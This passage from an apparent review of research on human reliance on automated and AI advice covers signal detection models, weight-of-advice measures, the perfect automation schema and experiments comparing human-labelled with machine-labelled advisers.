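Omission errors work the same way. If the aid sounds an alarm when it detects a soldier and is otherwise silent, an ideal user with a d′ of 1.5 also misses 76% of the soldiers that the aid misses.

In Skitka's flight experiment, the gauges and the map were never wrong, so the ideal shift in criterion for students who read them was close to zero. The wrong recommendations they followed do show over-reliance. But reading the gauges took attention away from the tracking task, and the model doesn't account for time or effort. It also assumes that the person and the aid make independent errors. If they tend to make the same errors, the ideal shift is smaller.

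### How real users compare with the ideal

Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, measure over-use and under-use of an aid by dividing the distance between a person's two cut-offs, expressed as ln β, by the ideal distance. Someone who ignores the aid scores 0, an ideal user scores 1, and a score above 1 means too much trust.

How much a poor score matters depends on how the user and the aid compare. If both have a d′ of 1, the best possible combination of their judgments reaches about 1.3. If the aid's d′ is only 0.5, the best combination reaches 1.08, so the user has little to gain and can do worse than she would alone if she trusts the aid too much. If the aid's d′ is 2, the best combination reaches 2.06, and a user who trusts the aid too little does worse than it would without her.

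Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, tested 113 people in three experiments at Flinders University in Australia. Participants judged whether images of random dots were mostly blue or mostly orange, when the split was about 52 to 48. They were asked to imagine that they were geologists sorting a mineral. The aid gave its answer before each image appeared, and participants knew that it was right 93% of the time. Its answers came from random numbers that depended only on the correct colour, so its errors were independent of the participants' errors, as the benchmark requires.

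Participants classified about 84% of images correctly alone and about 90% with the aid, but they would have reached 93% by always following it. Their average criteria were −0.54 when the aid indicated "orange" (the signal) and +0.60 when it indicated "blue". The ideal values were −1.19 and +1.19, so participants shifted their criteria about half as far as they should have.

With these averages, the formula above implies that participants repeated about 29% of the aid's false alarms, twice their unaided false-alarm rate of 14%. An ideal user would have repeated about 54%, so participants were still relying on the aid too little. Counting only commission errors would have led to the opposite conclusion, that they relied on it too much.

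This under-use may have nothing to do with distrust of machines. In experiments without any adviser, people also move their criterion too little when signals become more common or errors have worse consequences. Researchers call this "sluggish beta", and Meyer and Kuchar cite examples from quality inspection, dental images and military target detection.

A difference between the criteria measured after "signal" and "no signal" advice does not prove that people shift their criterion, since any tendency to agree with the aid would produce it. Bartlett and McCarley compared the contingent criterion model with one in which people defer to the aid on some decisions, however sure they are of their own view. The two models fitted almost equally well. Bartlett and McCarley preferred the contingent criterion model, partly because the other fitted best when people's rates of deference were spread evenly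 from never to always, which would mean that people had no common tendency.

*Identifying inefficient strategies in automation-aided signal detection* (Tikhomirov, Bartlett and colleagues, 2023) used easier and harder versions of a task to study how people use automated advice. In its 2022 preprint, the best-fitting model was a mixture in which people choose at random on each trial between shifting their criterion and deferring to the advice. A machine label might therefore make people demand less evidence before they agree, or make them defer more often without considering the evidence, and the criterion measure c alone could not distinguish these effects.

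Later work found that people fall furthest short of ideal use when an aid could help them most. In *Leaving money on the table*, 127 participants used the aid least efficiently when it was most reliable and when their own task was hardest. Bartlett (2018), in *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use*, found that people came close to ideal use of a 60% reliable aid, but only because it is best to ignore an aid that is nearly worthless. She also presented the aid's judgments as confidence ratings, likelihood ratios or verbal descriptions, but none made people much more efficient. *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task* (2021) reports results even further below the ideal than those from abstract tasks.

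McCarley (2020), in *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, reports that people with an automated aid were much less efficient than pairs of human collaborators. The comparison is between two kinds of team, so it does not measure the effect of labeling the same advice as human or machine.

### Weight of advice

When answers are numbers, researchers usually calculate the weight of advice:

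weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (advice − first answer)

Someone who first answers 100, sees advice of 160 and settles on 130 has moved 30 of the 60 units toward the advice, giving it a weight of 0.5. Average weights are commonly between 0.2 and 0.3, according to *Decline, Adopt, or Compromise* (Himmelstein and Budescu, 2022).

The formula divides by zero when the advice equals the first answer, so researchers have to drop those trials, in which the advice confirmed what the person already thought and may have made her more confident. Advice that is close to the first answer can also produce a very large weight. If the first answer is 100, the advice 102 and the final answer 106, the weight is 3, although the person changed her answer by only 6. Hou and Jung avoided such small denominators by placing every suggestion at least 6 units from the first answer.

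Researchers must also choose how to handle weights below 0 or above 1. Many truncate them, counting anything below 0 as 0 and anything above 1 as 1. Suppose five people have weights of 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 3. The mean is 1.0 without truncation, 0.6 with it, and 0.5 if the researcher drops the last person instead. Truncation can also hide an effect of the label. If a label annoys some people so much that they move away from the advice, their negative weights become zeros, and they look the same as people who ignored it.

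A weight also needs a benchmark. If a person's errors and the adviser's are independent and average out to zero, the most accurate combination gives the advice a weight of

(own error)² ÷ [(own error)² + (adviser's error)²]

where "error" means the standard deviation of each one's errors. Two equally accurate people should meet in the middle, at 0.5. If the adviser's errors are typically half as large as the person's own, the ideal weight is 0.8. An average weight of 0.6 would then be disuse.

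The weight of advice doesn't depend on the correct answer, so it can't be used by itself to detect commission errors. The person who moved from 100 to 130 has a weight of 0.5 whether the truth was 160 and she halved her error, or the truth was 100 and the advice led her away from a perfect answer. To detect commission errors, a researcher has to compare the accuracy of the first and final answers, or calculate weights separately for advice that the experimenter made wrong on purpose.

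### Ignoring, adopting and compromising

A mean weight of 0.5 may not describe any participant, since half may have ignored the advice and the other half adopted it completely. Soll and Larrick pointed out in 2009 that weights typically cluster at 0, at 1 and somewhere in between. Himmelstein and Budescu found this pattern in all three datasets they reanalysed.

They use a dual hurdle model, which treats a response to advice as up to two steps. First, the person declines the advice, adopts it or decides to compromise. If she compromises, she then chooses how much weight to give it. The model estimates the probability of each choice in the first step and the average weight in the second, along with the influence of factors such as the source label on both. Ignoring weights outside the range from 0 to 1, the ordinary mean combines them as follows:

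mean weight = share who adopt + (share who compromise × their average weight)

In an example with invented numbers, 40% of people decline advice from a human, 10% adopt it, and 50% compromise, giving it an average weight of 0.4. If declining counts as 0 and adopting as 1, the mean weight is 0.10 + 0.20 = 0.30. Under a machine label, 30% decline, 20% adopt, and the 50% who compromise still give the advice an average weight of 0.4. The mean rises to 0.40, entirely because more people adopt the advice and fewer decline it. Himmelstein and Budescu found this kind of effect when they reanalysed the data of Logg and colleagues.

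They call the first step low-effort and the second high-effort, which would make the model useful for telling whether people are saving effort or weighing the advice carefully. But the model uses only people's answers, and someone may decline advice after long thought or compromise without thinking. The three categories can also depend on the answer format. If a person answers 100, is advised 101, and can give only whole numbers, she cannot compromise.

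Helmer, Ventura and colleagues, in *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, applied the model to more than 100,000 responses from 49 judge-advisor studies. Compromise was the most common response and full adoption was fairly rare, but the studies varied widely, and in some, people rejected the advice more often than they compromised. A mean of 0.3 may therefore reflect very different behaviour in different studies.

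In *Do people rely on ChatGPT more than their peers* (Fu and Hanaki, 2024), students estimated how much of a news article a human had written, saw an estimate from ChatGPT or from other people, and could then revise their own. Fu and Hanaki first modelled whether a student used the advice at all, and then how much weight she gave it, correcting for the fact that people who use advice are not a random sample. When the advice was further from a student's first answer, she was more likely to use it but gave it less weight. These two effects would partly cancel out in a simple average.

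### Agreement, switching and trust

The agreement rate is the share of final answers that match the advice. It is easy to calculate but includes cases where the person would have given that answer anyway. The student with a d′ of 1.5 would match the 90% accurate aid on 72% of slides without seeing its answers. If she used it ideally, she would match it on 96%, which could be mistaken for blind obedience. To count the commission errors that the advice caused, researchers need the agreement rate for wrong advice alone and the rate at which people would give the same wrong answers unaided.

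The switch rate avoids this problem by counting only cases in which the advice contradicts the person's first answer. In a yes-or-no task, anyone who switches to wrong advice must have been right at first, so every such switch is a commission error. But people who answer before seeing the advice anchor on their own answer, so switch rates do not measure how many errors they would make if they saw the advice first.

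Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, examined how often people changed their answers in ten datasets on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. When an AI contradicted people's first answer, they adopted its advice 34% of the time if it was right and 20% of the time if it was wrong. Berger and colleagues analyse such figures with signal detection theory, treating correct advice as the signal. A hit means following correct advice, d′ measures how well people tell correct advice from wrong advice, and a positive c means reluctance to follow any advice. The two averages give a d′ of about 0.43 and a c of about +0.63, so people were poor at recognising when the AI was right and reluctant to change their answers. When they disagreed with the AI, it was right more often than they were.

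Many researchers define appropriate reliance as following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, point out that this can lead to a contradiction. A person with an AI may do worse than the AI alone, which suggests that she relies on it too little. Yet most of her lost accuracy may come from accepting wrong advice, which the definition counts as relying on it too much. Guo and colleagues instead define reliance as the probability of following the AI when the person and the AI disagree, and call it excessive only if it is higher than that of a rational person with the same information. They then distinguish losses caused by following the AI too often or too rarely from losses caused by following it in the wrong cases.

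Another invented example shows the difference. A person and an AI disagree on 100 yes-or-no cases, 60 with blurred images and 40 with sharp ones. The AI is right on 54 of the blurred images and 10 of the sharp ones, and the person is right on the rest.

| User | Follows the AI on | Correct answers | Commission errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | All 60 blurred images | 84 | 6 |
| Relies too little | 30 blurred images | 60 | 3 |
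| Chooses the wrong cases | 40 blurred and 20 sharp images | 58 | 19 |

The user who relies too little makes the fewest commission errors but gets 24 fewer answers right than the rational user. The user who chooses the wrong cases follows the AI as often as the rational user does, in 60 cases out of 100, so her overall switch rate looks ideal. Telling her to trust the AI less would not help much, because she needs to learn which images it gets wrong.

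Trust ratings record how reliable people think an adviser is or how willing they would be to depend on it. They can't be used to detect commission errors, because they don't include people's answers to the task. They are useful for explaining behaviour measured in other ways. Fu and Hanaki found that students' stated beliefs about each source predicted both whether they used its advice and how much weight they gave it. These beliefs did not differ significantly between students asked before the task and those asked after it, which is some evidence that students were not just describing what they had already done.

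## Detection tasks with aids labelled expert, novice or machine

In *The Perceived Utility of Human and Automated Aids in a Visual Detection Task*, Dzindolet, Pierce and colleagues (2002) report three experiments with students at Cameron University in Oklahoma. The students rated automated aids more favourably than human ones but were more likely to disuse them. They tended to prefer their own judgment to either kind of aid.

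The 2001 Army report on the soldier slides describes studies by the same four researchers, probably the same experiments. Dzindolet and colleagues told half the students that they would see the contrast-detecting routine's decisions on 200 slides, and the other half that they would see the previous participant's. Both groups read that their aid was not perfect. Students expected about 14 errors from the routine and 46 from the previous participant, which correspond to accuracies of 93% and 77%.

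The researchers called this high expectation a "bias toward automation" and distinguished it from automation bias, which is using a machine's answers as a mental shortcut. They thought the expectation was specific to machines, but that people would use a human aid's answers as a shortcut too.

### The choice that revealed disuse

After the last slide, students chose whether to be rewarded for their own answers or the aid's, and this choice was the measure of disuse. They could earn 50 cents in cafeteria coupons for every correct answer on ten randomly chosen slides.

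This measure of reliance is unusual because the students chose only once, so they could not use the aid only on the slides where they felt unsure. Little money was at stake, too. A student who was right on 80% of slides would lose about 50 cents on average by turning down an aid that was right on 90%.

Many of their written reasons had nothing to do with accuracy. In one of the experiments, 23% wrote that they trusted themselves more than the automated aid. Others felt obliged to rely on themselves, and one wrote that earnings should depend on "how well I did or didn't do". Of the students with a human aid, 44% gave a reason of this kind, compared with 17% of those with an automated aid. A student who refused to profit from a fellow student's answers may still have thought those answers were good. But this sense of obligation should have led to more disuse of human aids than of automated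 ones, so it can't explain the opposite result.

Some students learned that they and the aid had made about the same number of errors. Of these, 71% explained that they wouldn't earn more by switching to the aid's answers. Dzindolet and colleagues suggest that keeping their own answers gave the students an illusion of control. Doing so was not disuse, though, because they lost nothing by it.

Students who saw the routine's answer first had an error rate of 27% when the routine was wrong and 13% when it was right. The contingent criterion model suggests that they relied on the routine too little if their unaided d′ was about 1.5, though Dzindolet and colleagues read the result as misuse. In the model, a student with that d′ who made the best use of the routine would average about 52% errors when it was wrong and 8% when it was right, across its three levels of accuracy. The comparison is rough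 because the researchers calculated error from the whole range of confidence ratings, not from yes-or-no answers alone.

### From high expectations to disuse

Dzindolet and colleagues proposed the perfect automation schema to explain why students rated automated aids higher but underused them more. Under this schema, people expect automation to be nearly faultless and lose trust in it sharply once it errs. Because a student expects very few errors from the automated aid, she notices and remembers the ones it makes. She then underestimates its accuracy, trusts it less and relies on herself. She expects a fellow student to make errors, so those errors reduce her trust less. The students made their predictions about the aids before seeing any errors and their choice after seeing many, so they could rate the automated aid higher and still be less willing to rely on it.

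High expectations alone would not produce this reversal. Suppose an aid makes 5 errors on its first 20 slides, and a student learns of each one. If she revises her opinion of the aid gradually, she combines this record with her starting expectation, which counts as much as another 20 slides. Or she may assume that a machine either works or doesn't, and start out believing there is a 90% chance that the aid is sound and right on 97% of slides, and a 10% chance that it is defective and right on only 55%.

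| The aid, and how she judges it | Accuracy she expects at first | Accuracy she expects after 5 errors in 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Person, gradually | 77% | 76% |
| Machine, gradually | 93% | 84% |
| Machine, as sound or defective | 93% | 57% |

After five errors in 20 slides, the gradual judge is disappointed in the machine but still thinks it is better than the person. The student who divides machines into sound and defective ones is now about 94% sure that this one is defective, because a sound machine would very rarely make that many errors. She therefore has good reason to prefer the person.

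So disappointment alone doesn't explain why people would use a machine less than a person who made the same errors. They must also notice or remember more of the machine's errors, or draw a more drastic conclusion from each. Telling people how many errors were made ought to help with faulty memory, and Dzindolet and colleagues report that feedback on the routine's superior performance reduced disuse. But in another experiment they cite, 67% of students ignored the automated aid's decisions even after learning that it had made half as many errors as they had.

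### Two beliefs in one schema

In *Measuring Individual Differences in the Perfect Automation Schema*, Huber, Lee and colleagues (2015) wrote a questionnaire that divides the schema into two beliefs, high expectations of automation and all-or-none thinking (the belief that automation either works or doesn't). In two studies, people filled in the questionnaire, worked with imperfect automated aids and reported their trust. People who scored higher on all-or-none thinking lost more trust after the aid made errors, but people with higher expectations did not. Scores on the two parts were weakly related, and Huber and colleagues concluded that all-or-none thinking may represent the schema best.

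Their result agrees with the example above, in which all-or-none thinking caused the collapse. The weak correlation between the two parts is less certain, because later researchers found that the answers within each part were not very consistent, which makes any correlation look weaker. They wrote a revised scale. If both parts had a reliability of 0.6, where 1 is perfect, a true correlation of 0.5 between two beliefs would appear to be only 0.3.

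Three other studies related these beliefs to how much people trusted the automation, whereas Huber and colleagues related them to how far trust fell after errors. Two used a simulated robot, and the third asked F-16 pilots about the system that automatically steers their aircraft away from the ground. In all three, people with high expectations trusted the automation more, but all-or-none thinking made no clear difference. These results may be compatible with those of Huber and colleagues, because high expectations may raise trust in general while all-or-none thinking may determine how far it drops after an error.

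If so, a person can have one belief without the other, and calling the pair a "schema" overstates how closely they are connected. A more basic problem with explaining a label effect this way is that the questionnaire covers only beliefs about automation. Someone who stops trusting a machine after a single mistake may stop trusting colleagues just as quickly. In that case, her all-or-none thinking would lower her reliance under both labels and leave the difference between them unchanged.

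### Experts and novices in luggage screening

In the soldier experiments, the human aid was a fellow student with no claim to any skill, while the machine was a routine written for the task, so the comparison mixed source with pedigree. Madhavan (2005) separated the two in her dissertation, *Effects of Information Source, Pedigree and Reliability on Operators' Utilization of Decision Support Systems*. Participants screened airline luggage with advice from a human or an automated aid. Madhavan described the aid as an expert or a novice and varied its accuracy. She presented the "novice" machine as newly developed and the "expert" machine as well proven.

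When both aids were labelled novice, participants relied more on the machine than on the human. When both were labelled expert, errors by the machine reversed this preference. Changing the label from novice to expert was therefore enough to turn algorithm appreciation into algorithm aversion.

The aids labelled expert provide the better test of the schema, because people presumably expect a lot from a human expert too. If errors reduce use of an adviser only by disappointing high expectations, they should have reduced use of both experts. They reduced use of the machine more, which suggests that people hold machines to a harsher standard. But the schema attributes disuse to lost trust, and participants reported more trust in automation than in humans throughout when asked after the task, even though they had made less use of the expert machine.

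Perhaps people's ratings reflected what they think of machines in general, while their answers depended on the particular bag. People might also have trusted the machine but thought they were better at spotting its mistakes than a human expert's. Madhavan measured how much participants depended on the advice and how accurate they thought it was, but neither measure can distinguish between these explanations. A researcher would need to compare sensitivity under the two labels to see whether people who overruled the machine were picking out its errors or rejecting good advice as well.

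### Why errors on easy targets matter

In 2007, Madhavan and her supervisor Wiegmann published an article on this research under nearly the same title. Madhavan's later paper *Is Ignorance Bliss?* describes one of the findings, about targets that the machine missed but the participant easily saw. Participants whose machine was labelled "novice" were probably the most sensitive to these errors. Such errors can undermine trust even in a machine that is more accurate overall than a person working alone.

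Without feedback, a machine's failure to spot an obvious target is one of the few errors a person can be sure about. If the machine misses a well-hidden knife, the person probably misses it too and never learns of the error. A machine that misses ten easy targets will therefore seem worse than one that misses ten difficult ones, although they are equally accurate.

Feedback after every bag would reveal the difficult misses too, but people might still draw the wrong conclusion from the easy ones. A colleague who can't see a knife across the middle of a bag is unlikely to find one behind a laptop. The same inference is much weaker for a program, which may miss obvious objects but detect hidden ones. People who judge a program as they would judge a colleague will conclude from an easy miss that it performs poorly in general. Yet easy misses are the least harmful, because the person can correct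 them.

This is another possible explanation for low reliance on machines, and it does not assume that people expect perfection. If people can think of an excuse for a colleague's easy miss, such as a moment's distraction, but not for a program's, the label would have an effect even when the errors are identical.

Madhavan suggests that people with a novice machine reacted strongly to easy errors because they expected too little of new technology, whereas the perfect automation schema attributes strong reactions to expecting too much. Both could be true, since an error may confirm a low opinion or contradict a high one. But if both low and high expectations can make errors count for more, any loss of trust can be explained afterwards, so researchers have to measure expectations in advance and specify which reaction should follow.

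### Describing a machine as new, or as an expert

A source label can also change reliance simply by giving more information about the source. In *Is Ignorance Bliss?*, 40 students checked 400 X-ray images of luggage, a fifth of which contained a knife. They saw each image for four seconds and then read the diagnosis of the same automated system, which was right 70% of the time in one half of the task and 90% in the other. One group knew only that the system was automated. The other group also read about its development and functions, and that it was new and unproven.

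The group that read this lukewarm description trusted the system more. When the system was 70% accurate and reported no knife, they agreed with it 74% of the time, against 63% for the group without the description. In some of the soldier studies, students read how the routine scanned a photograph for contrasts. If the students who compared the routine with "the previous participant" also read this, the extra detail may have improved their opinion of it, apart from any effect of the machine label.

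Madhavan concludes that the description led students to use the system more appropriately, but they may only have agreed with it more often. Among 1,000 such images, 200 contain a knife. A system that is 70% accurate on images with and without a knife will report 140 of these knives and 240 that aren't there, so only 37% of its knife reports are correct. Students agreed with 57% of these reports. They could see the images, so they had some basis for choosing which reports to accept, but agreeing with more reports would not obviously have been an improvement.

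In Spain's (2009) dissertation, *The Effects of Automation Expertise, System Confidence, and Image Quality on Trust, Compliance, and Performance*, 115 people looked for hidden enemy targets in simulated radar images. Everyone had help from an automated system, labelled "expert" for some and "novice" for others, which also reported how confident it was. The system's expertise affected people's trust, how often they followed its advice, and how well they detected targets, especially when the images were poor. People with the expert system gave more false alarms.

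The false alarms suggest that the word "expert" lowered people's criterion for reporting a target. This need not be a mistake, because people who can see less for themselves should rely more on a useful aid. Participants were less careful with the system's confidence ratings. Spain thinks they judged these by analogy instead of working out what each rating implied, which left their trust poorly matched to the system when it gave low confidence ratings.

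Spain's experiment had no human adviser, so it cannot show whether the label "expert" benefits a machine adviser more than a human one. It does show that people can respond differently to two machines because of their pedigree alone.

### Newer detection experiments

More recent experiments have found less support for the schema. Rieger, Kugler and colleagues (2024), in *The (Im)perfect Automation Schema*, gave people a simulated medical X-ray task with support from an AI, a human expert or a human novice. The support was perfect at first, then contained errors, then was perfect again. People trusted the expert most, the AI less and the novice least, and ranked the three in the same order for reliability. Trust fell when the errors began and recovered when they stopped. The three groups did not differ in how much they forgave their adviser.

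Rieger and colleagues conclude that people have an "imperfect automation schema". Under the perfect automation schema, people should have trusted the AI very highly at first, then lost more trust in it than in either human. Their ranking puts the AI between the two humans, as in Hou and Jung's six-label experiment.

Three online experiments from 2020 and 2021 had already found similar results. In each, about 270 to 280 people judged loan applications, X-rays or images of chemical containers with advice from an AI, a conventional decision support system or an experienced colleague. They read that their adviser was more than 90% reliable. For half of them, the seventh of ten recommendations was plainly wrong, such as full approval of a loan for someone with no job and large debts. People trusted the colleague most in all three tasks. In the X-ray task, average trust was 83 out of 100 for the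 colleague and 66 for the AI. The error reduced people's trust in their adviser in the X-ray and container tasks. It did not reduce trust in the machines more than trust in the colleague in any of the three tasks.

Despite these ratings, participants in the loan task stayed about equally close to the recommendations whether or not they were labelled as coming from the colleague. Because they could not tell overtrust from inattention, the researchers excluded 77 people who had copied the plainly wrong recommendation exactly. These were the clearest commission errors, so the remaining data cannot show which source label produced more of them.

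Not every recent comparison has gone against the schema. In studies from around 2021 of people working with human or robot partners, robots lost more trust than humans after a failure, but only when people could attribute the failure to something specific, and mainly when it concerned ability rather than good intentions. In *Who's the real expert here?*, participants chose routes for a military convoy with a human and an automated adviser at the same time, and they leaned toward trusting the human.

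The human expert in the newer experiments probably explains part of the difference from Dzindolet's results, but not all of it, because Madhavan's participants also had a human expert and still reported more trust in automation. Opinions of machines may also have changed between 2005 and the early 2020s, when "AI" had become a familiar label with a mixed reputation. The tasks changed too, from screening luggage to judging medical scans and loans, where people may think a human's judgment matters more. Separating these explanations would require repeating the luggage experiment with its original labels. The 2024 X-ray experiment could not separate them because it had an expert and a novice human but only one kind of AI. None of these experiments can show what people now expect from the much more capable systems of 2026.

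## Estimation tasks that compare human and machine advisers

When the answer is a number, researchers usually use the judge-advisor design and measure the weight of advice. People tend to give any advice too little weight, and experiments have had mixed results on whether a machine label makes them discount it more or less.

### Stock forecasts from an expert or a statistical method

Önkal, Goodwin and colleagues (2009), in *The relative influence of advice from human experts and statistical methods*, asked people to forecast stock prices and give intervals that should contain them. All participants then saw the same advised forecasts and adjusted their own. One group read that the advice came from a human expert, and the other that it came from a statistical method.

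The advice made both groups' forecasts more accurate and their intervals better calibrated, but participants discounted it much more when they thought it came from the statistical method. This algorithm aversion probably made their forecasts somewhat less accurate than they could have been.

In a second study, each participant had two advisers. When both were experts or both were statistical methods, the label made no difference to how much influence the advice had, but when there was one of each, participants gave much more weight to the expert. The lack of a difference between the matching pairs is somewhat at odds with the first study, in which people discounted a statistical method even with no expert beside it. Perhaps a second method reassured people who would have doubted a single one.

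Önkal and colleagues compared a person with stated credentials to a method without any, so their result may reflect respect for experts as much as dislike of statistics.

### Algorithm appreciation with ordinary people as advisers

A decade later, Logg and colleagues found the opposite. Most of their advice was an average of earlier participants' answers. Such an average is both an estimate by people and the output of a very simple algorithm, so the researchers could use either label without lying.

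In one experiment, 202 people guessed someone's weight from a photograph. They then saw an estimate of 163 pounds, attributed to either an algorithm or the average of past participants. The true weight was 164 pounds. On average, people moved 45% of the way from their first guess toward the advice under the algorithm label and 30% under the human label. Their confidence that they were within 10 pounds of the true weight rose by about 9 points out of 100 with the algorithm label and 4 with the human label.

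Logg and colleagues repeated the comparison with less objective questions. Participants predicted the chart positions of pop songs, or how attractive, funny and enjoyable as a dinner date one stranger would find another.

| Task | Participants | Human adviser | Weight, human label | Weight, algorithm label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Body weight | 202 | Average of past participants | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Song rankings | 215 | 275 participants combined | 0.21 | 0.37 |
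| Romantic attraction | 286 | 48 people | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| Body weight, students | 154, in three groups | One other participant | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Visual estimate with a known pool | 671 | One person drawn from 314 | 0.24 | 0.34 |

The third group of students chose their adviser before seeing the advice, and 39 of 52 picked the algorithm over another participant. So appreciation of the algorithm did not depend on people being offered only one adviser.

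Logg and colleagues showed 119 researchers the materials for the romantic attraction task and offered them a chance at a $100 bonus for accurate predictions. On average, the researchers expected people to give human advice 0.14 more weight than algorithmic advice, but participants had given it about 0.11 less.

Confusion about the word "algorithm" is unlikely to explain the effect. Of 226 people who defined it, 42% described it as mathematics or calculation, and another 26% described it as a step-by-step procedure. In the first experiment, people who were more comfortable with numbers relied more on the algorithm, but not more on human advice. Older people relied on the algorithm as much as younger people did.

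### Choosing between an algorithm and oneself

Much of the earlier evidence for algorithm aversion came from people who chose between a machine's answer and their own. Logg and colleagues suspected that these people were overrating themselves, so they varied whose estimate people could choose instead of the machine's. They told 403 people that they would estimate a US state's rank by number of departing airline passengers, and that their pay would depend on accuracy. Some participants chose whether to be paid for a statistical model's estimate or their own. Others chose between the model's estimate and another participant's.

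Among Logg's participants, 88% chose the model over another participant, and 66% chose it over their own judgment. Most students in the soldier experiments kept their own answers, but they had finished 200 slides and seen the aid make errors. Logg's participants chose before making any estimate, so they had no answers of their own to defend.

The 88% figure probably overstates the effect of the machine label. Participants read that "thoughtful analysts" had built the "sophisticated" model, but they read no similar praise of the other participant.

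### National security professionals

In their last main experiment, Logg and colleagues compared 301 online workers with 70 people who worked in US national security. Both samples repeated the body-weight task and estimated the chances of three events: that Tesla would deliver more than 80,000 electric cars in 2016, that a North American or European government would impose sanctions over a cyber attack by the end of 2016, and that Britain would formally begin to leave the European Union before July 2017. The human advice for the three forecasts came from competitors in a forecasting tournament.

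Across the four tasks, the online workers gave more weight to the algorithm, while the professionals heavily discounted both advisers. Expertise therefore reduced the label effect mainly by making people less willing to take advice from anyone. The samples also differed in other ways. For example, 67 of the 70 professionals were men.

Logg and colleagues conclude that the professionals' stubbornness made them less accurate than the online workers who had the algorithm's advice. The three forecasts are a weak test of that conclusion. Accuracy was measured by Brier scores, which run from 0 for a perfect forecast to 2. The advice scored 0.08 on Tesla and 0.42 on Britain, but 1.55 on sanctions, because it gave only a 12% chance to an event that happened. Its average was 0.68, worse than the 0.50 a person would have scored by answering 50% to all three questions. Advice this poor can still improve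 worse forecasts, but the professionals had some reason to be wary of it.

### Counting crowds of different sizes

In *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence* (2021), Bogert, Schecter and Watson tested whether the label effect depends on task difficulty. Online workers estimated the number of people in ten photographs, from about 15 in the easiest to 5,000 in the hardest. Each easy picture was an enlarged corner of a hard one. The advice came from "an algorithm trained on 5000 images" or from the average guess of 5,000 other people.

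In the first experiment, each of 530 people saw only one label. They gave the algorithm's advice about 0.11 more weight than the crowd's on easy pictures, and the difference was 0.036 larger on hard pictures. In the second experiment, 514 people saw both labels. They showed no significant preference on easy pictures, but the difference in the algorithm's favor was again larger on hard pictures, by 0.038.

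The advice in both experiments was always the true count, so neither can show commission errors. Suppose a picture contains 600 people and someone first guesses 400. If she gives the advice a weight of 0.5, she answers 500, and if she adopts it completely, she answers 600. Someone who believes anything a computer tells her therefore gets the best possible score. The experiments can show that the algorithm label made people more willing to accept a true answer, but not whether they would have accepted a false one as readily.

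In a third experiment, the suggested number was twice the true count for half the pictures. People gave this bad advice less weight than good advice, by 0.11 when it came from the crowd and a little over 0.14 when it came from the algorithm. Bogert and colleagues conclude that people penalise algorithms more than crowds for bad advice.

But their regression also implies that people gave the bad advice more weight under the algorithm label than under the crowd label. The estimated difference is about 0.06 on easy pictures and 0.10 on hard ones, but it is uncertain, because the confidence interval for the smaller figure runs from almost zero to 0.12. If the difference is real, people were slightly better at noticing bad advice when it was attributed to the algorithm, but still gave it more weight.

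A lower weight doesn't necessarily mean a smaller error, either. Someone who guesses 80 when the true number is 100 ends at 88 if she gives correct advice a weight of 0.4. If the advice is 200 and she gives it a weight of 0.3, she ends at 116, which is further from 100. The weights therefore don't measure how much the false counts increased people's errors.

The label also seems to have affected how people worked before they saw the advice. In the first experiment, people whose adviser was labeled an algorithm were more confident in their first guesses and spent slightly less time on each problem. Neither difference was present on the first picture, before anyone had received advice. This is a hint that people relax when they expect a machine's help, though the difference in time was barely significant.

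Bogert and colleagues excluded 14 people from the first experiment because they had always ignored the advice or always adopted it exactly. Excluding so few people would not have changed the averages much, but it would have removed anyone who deferred completely to the algorithm.

### Advisers with the same stated accuracy

Participants in these experiments had to guess how good each adviser was. But in *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?*, Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues (2022) told everyone that their adviser was 80% accurate. Participants answered 32 questions of one type, such as whether a painting was Baroque or Romantic, by placing a marker on a scale between the two answers. They then saw advice with an icon of a person or a computer and could move the marker.

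The advice under both labels was the average of about 50 earlier people's answers. The researchers sometimes shifted this average toward or away from the correct answer. The advice's true accuracy ranged from 73% to 81%. The table gives the share of responses in which people moved the marker by at least 3.5% of the scale.

| Task | Participants | Accuracy before advice | Accuracy of advice | Changed, human label | Changed, AI label |
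|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Period of a painting | 147 | 65.7% | 76.6% | 46.0% | 52.3% |
| City in a photograph | 94 | 72.1% | 80.5% | 48.2% | 54.5% |
| Sarcasm in online posts | 97 | 72.9% | 78.9% | 39.8% | 34.0% |
| Income from personal details | 98 | 70.4% | 73.4% | 41.8% | 47.5% |

On three of the tasks, people were about 6 percentage points more likely to change their answer if the advice came from an AI, but on detecting sarcasm they were 6 points less likely. This matched their opinions of the advisers. Most participants thought an AI would beat the average person at the first three tasks, while 80% thought the person would be better at detecting sarcasm.

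Vodrahalli and colleagues found no significant difference in the weight people gave to human and AI advice when they did change their responses. In the researchers' two-stage account, which resembles the dual hurdle model, the source affects whether people use the advice ("activation") but not how much they then change their answers ("integration"). But the researchers used a strict threshold for significance, so they could have missed a modest difference in the second stage.

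Participants' behaviour matched their opinions, which suggests that they did not simply accept the 80% figure, or that they thought two equally accurate advisers could make different kinds of mistake. The "AI" answers in this experiment were an average of human answers, so they would have shared many human mistakes, even if participants expected otherwise.

The role of opinions is also less certain than the four tasks suggest. When the researchers told new participants in the painting task that the advice was 65% or 95% accurate, people who thought their source was the better one were no longer more likely to use its advice. In the preprint of the same study, Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2021) also report mixed results from other countries, where opinions predicted use of the advice among 174 people in the UK but not clearly among 198 in Asia.

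The extra reliance on AI-labeled advice helped where the advice was much better than people's own judgment. In the painting task, participants who saw the AI label improved by 11.8 points and ended up about as accurate as the advice, while those who saw the human label improved by 7.1 points.

Vodrahalli and colleagues also asked 37 dermatologists whether to biopsy skin lesions in photographs. This time the advice came from a real image-recognition model, which was right in 83% of cases. Doctors changed 29.7% of their answers with the AI label and 29.8% with the human label. Both groups reached an accuracy of about 74%, so they would have done better to follow the advice every time.

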